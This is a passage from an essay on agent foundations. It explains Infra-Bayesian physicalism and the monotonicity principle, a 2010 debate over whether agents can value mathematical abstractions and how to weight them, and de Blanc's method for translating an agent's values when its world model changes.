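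The agent's preference is a loss function on pairs (γ, α), where lower values are better. Here γ is a list of the outputs of every relevant program, and α is the set of all such lists consistent with the state of the physical universe, which must include γ. If every list in α gives the same output for a program, the universe runs that program.

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If α contained one list on which the answer is 16 and another on which it is 42, nothing in the physical universe could depend on which was right, so nobody could have worked out 7 × 9 in their head, entered it into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. Since people have done these things, an agent in our universe can be confident that the universe has run this computation.

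As a small example, take a program that simulates a composer and returns 1 if she finishes her symphony and 0 if she gives up. An agent could have these losses:

| | The program's output is 1 | The program's output is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The universe runs it | 0 | 5 |
| The universe doesn't run it | 8 | 8 |

The agent cares about both what the program outputs and whether the universe runs it. The loss function could instead depend only on the output, in which case the agent would prefer one mathematical fact to another.

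The agent works out which computations the universe runs using a procedure called the bridge transform, which starts from the agent's joint beliefs about physics and the outputs of programs. These beliefs can't be a single probability distribution, because the procedure would then imply that the universe runs more or less every program. The agent instead has a set of distributions (strictly, of slightly more general objects) and chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. This lets it treat a program's output as an open question, although that output is already mathematically determined.

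In the original theory, the loss function must obey the monotonicity principle, which means the loss can't fall if the universe runs fewer computations. The table obeys this principle, because in each column the lower number is at least as high as the upper one. But suppose the composer is miserable when she gives up, and the agent would rather the universe not run the program at all in that case. The 5 would then become, say, 12, which would violate the principle.

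Kosoy points out that the rule makes the total destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, and that adding a causally separate world can never make things worse overall. It also implies that nothing is worse than death for a selfish agent. When a reader objected that people can easily imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy answered that she didn't know how the theory could model them, and that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

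The rule arises because the bridge transform never excludes the possibility that the universe runs additional computations, perhaps in details too small for the agent to have noticed. Ogren makes the rule unnecessary by starting the procedure from the cases in which the universe runs as few computations as the agent's beliefs allow. The drawback is that Kosoy and Appel had wanted an agent to become less uncertain about what the universe runs as it learns more about the universe's small details. They noted that this is hard to combine with being able to say that the universe definitely doesn't run something.

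### Does reality have a special role?

Kosoy and Appel's agent cares about which computations the physical universe runs, whereas Nesov's can care about structures that have nothing to do with the universe. Participants in the July 2010 discussion disagreed about whether a theory of choice should allow this. The participant who had asked about the parity of open eyes expected preferences about abstractions, especially infinite ones, to end badly. This participant argued that ethics is already hard, and that such preferences would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to it, mentioning Gödel's results and the dispute over axioms that assert the existence of extremely large infinite sets. Nesov was also alarmed by the prospect but had not found a way to avoid it.

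The participant's second argument was that human decision-making evolved in surroundings with one clear reality, so there is no reason to expect exactly one correct way of extending it to all mathematical structures. The participant predicted that there would be many decision theories giving different practical advice, and that tiny differences in a problem's description would lead people to act in completely different ways. A theory that included a notion of reality would be an exception, because it would be close to our existing ideas of choice.

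Nesov answered that the notion of "the real world" is useless as a foundation for studying choice, though he expected that one could describe it roughly, as one can describe "chair" or "anger". He also rejected the question of how to extend human goals to new cases, because people can already think about all sorts of things besides the real world and may already have preferences about some of them. He thought the task was to find out what those preferences are.

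The participant compared caring about unreal things to spending one's life trying to improve Tolkien's Middle-earth. Nesov replied that people do care about Middle-earth a tiny bit, although it doesn't exist. This reply has some merit, since readers can feel sorry about what happens to a character they know is invented. But they may instead care about the book or their experience of reading it, both of which are real.

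Nesov's answer is convincing as a point about method. If an agent values an abstraction, a theory that allows preferences only about real things will describe that agent wrongly. But he assumes that people already have definite preferences about abstractions. The cancer experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because how the figures were described changed many people's choices even about a familiar matter of life and death. People might correct themselves once they noticed that the figures were equivalent. It is less clear what would correct them when they are choosing between abstractions, and the objector's prediction about descriptions seems quite plausible there.

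### How much does each structure count?

An agent that values several structures also has to weigh them against each other. Suppose returning 1 produces 10 units of value in one structure and none in another, while returning 2 produces none in the first and 4 in the second. If the first structure has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the agent should return 1 when 10w > 4(1 − w), or w > 2/7. Two agents could agree on every theorem about both structures and still choose differently if their weights differ.

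If only one of the structures could be real, the weights would be ordinary probabilities, and evidence could change them. But an agent that values both doesn't need to know which is real. The objector pointed out that there is no standard way to assign weights to all mathematical structures, or even a clear definition of "all structures". Nesov thought logic could deal with the lack of a definition, since a set of axioms lets an agent reason about a whole class of structures at once. He considered the weights part of the agent's preference, so he didn't expect a standard set to suit everyone.

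The objector offered quantum mechanics as a case in which physics might supply the weights. On the many-worlds interpretation, the universe contains many branches, and physicists normally weight each branch by the square of a quantity called its amplitude. In a variant known as mangled worlds, complex things such as people and computers stop existing in branches whose weight is too low. The objector argued that if an agent decided to use the tenth power of the amplitude instead, there would soon be no branches left in which its decisions still had their intended effects. Nesov replied that not every agent cares what happens in this world, and that an agent doesn't have to exist in a world to influence it. The example therefore gives a reason to use the usual weights only to agents who want to survive and act in this universe, and it doesn't supply weights for structures outside physics.

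### When the model of the world changes

An agent may also discover that the things it values are not part of its best description of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case it no longer knows how to evaluate anything. Having the agent value only its own observations would avoid this, since these stay the same when the model changes, but de Blanc rejects this solution because an agent's designers usually care about the world, not the agent's sensor readings.

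His method translates the new model into the old one with a function φ, which matches each state of the new model with one or more states of the old model, using probabilities where the match is uncertain. If U was the old utility function, the agent evaluates a new state by first applying φ and then U. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give a prediction as close as possible to the original model's. The two models' predictions of what the agent sees should also match as closely as possible.

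De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that there are five positions. A search program tried ten random starting points and found several possible translations. The best one gives these results, where the last column adds a second goal for comparison:

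| New position | Matching old position | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent wanted to stand at the right end and still does, which seems correct. With the second goal, the new middle position gets half the value. This is a reasonable compromise, but the agent's original goal neither requires it nor rules it out. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large models.

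The method also relies on what the agent can see and do, so it is hard to apply to abstractions. A polygon has no states that change when the agent moves, and the set of real numbers produces no observations. Nesov's agent avoids some of the difficulty because the axioms that define what it values stay the same when it learns more physics. But if those axioms mention atoms and nothing in the universe fits the description, the agent still has to translate them.

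Kosoy and Appel reject the idea of giving each physical hypothesis its own translation into the terms the agent values. Suppose an agent values paperclips and favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Once a hypothesis contains a translation from physics into paperclips, it takes only a few more words to add that a constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips are red. This hypothesis is absurd as physics, but the agent would take it seriously because its description is short. Kosoy and Appel therefore define the loss function on computations, which are the same whatever the physics. Someone who wants diamonds still has to say which computations count as diamonds, and that definition may rest on mistaken physics.
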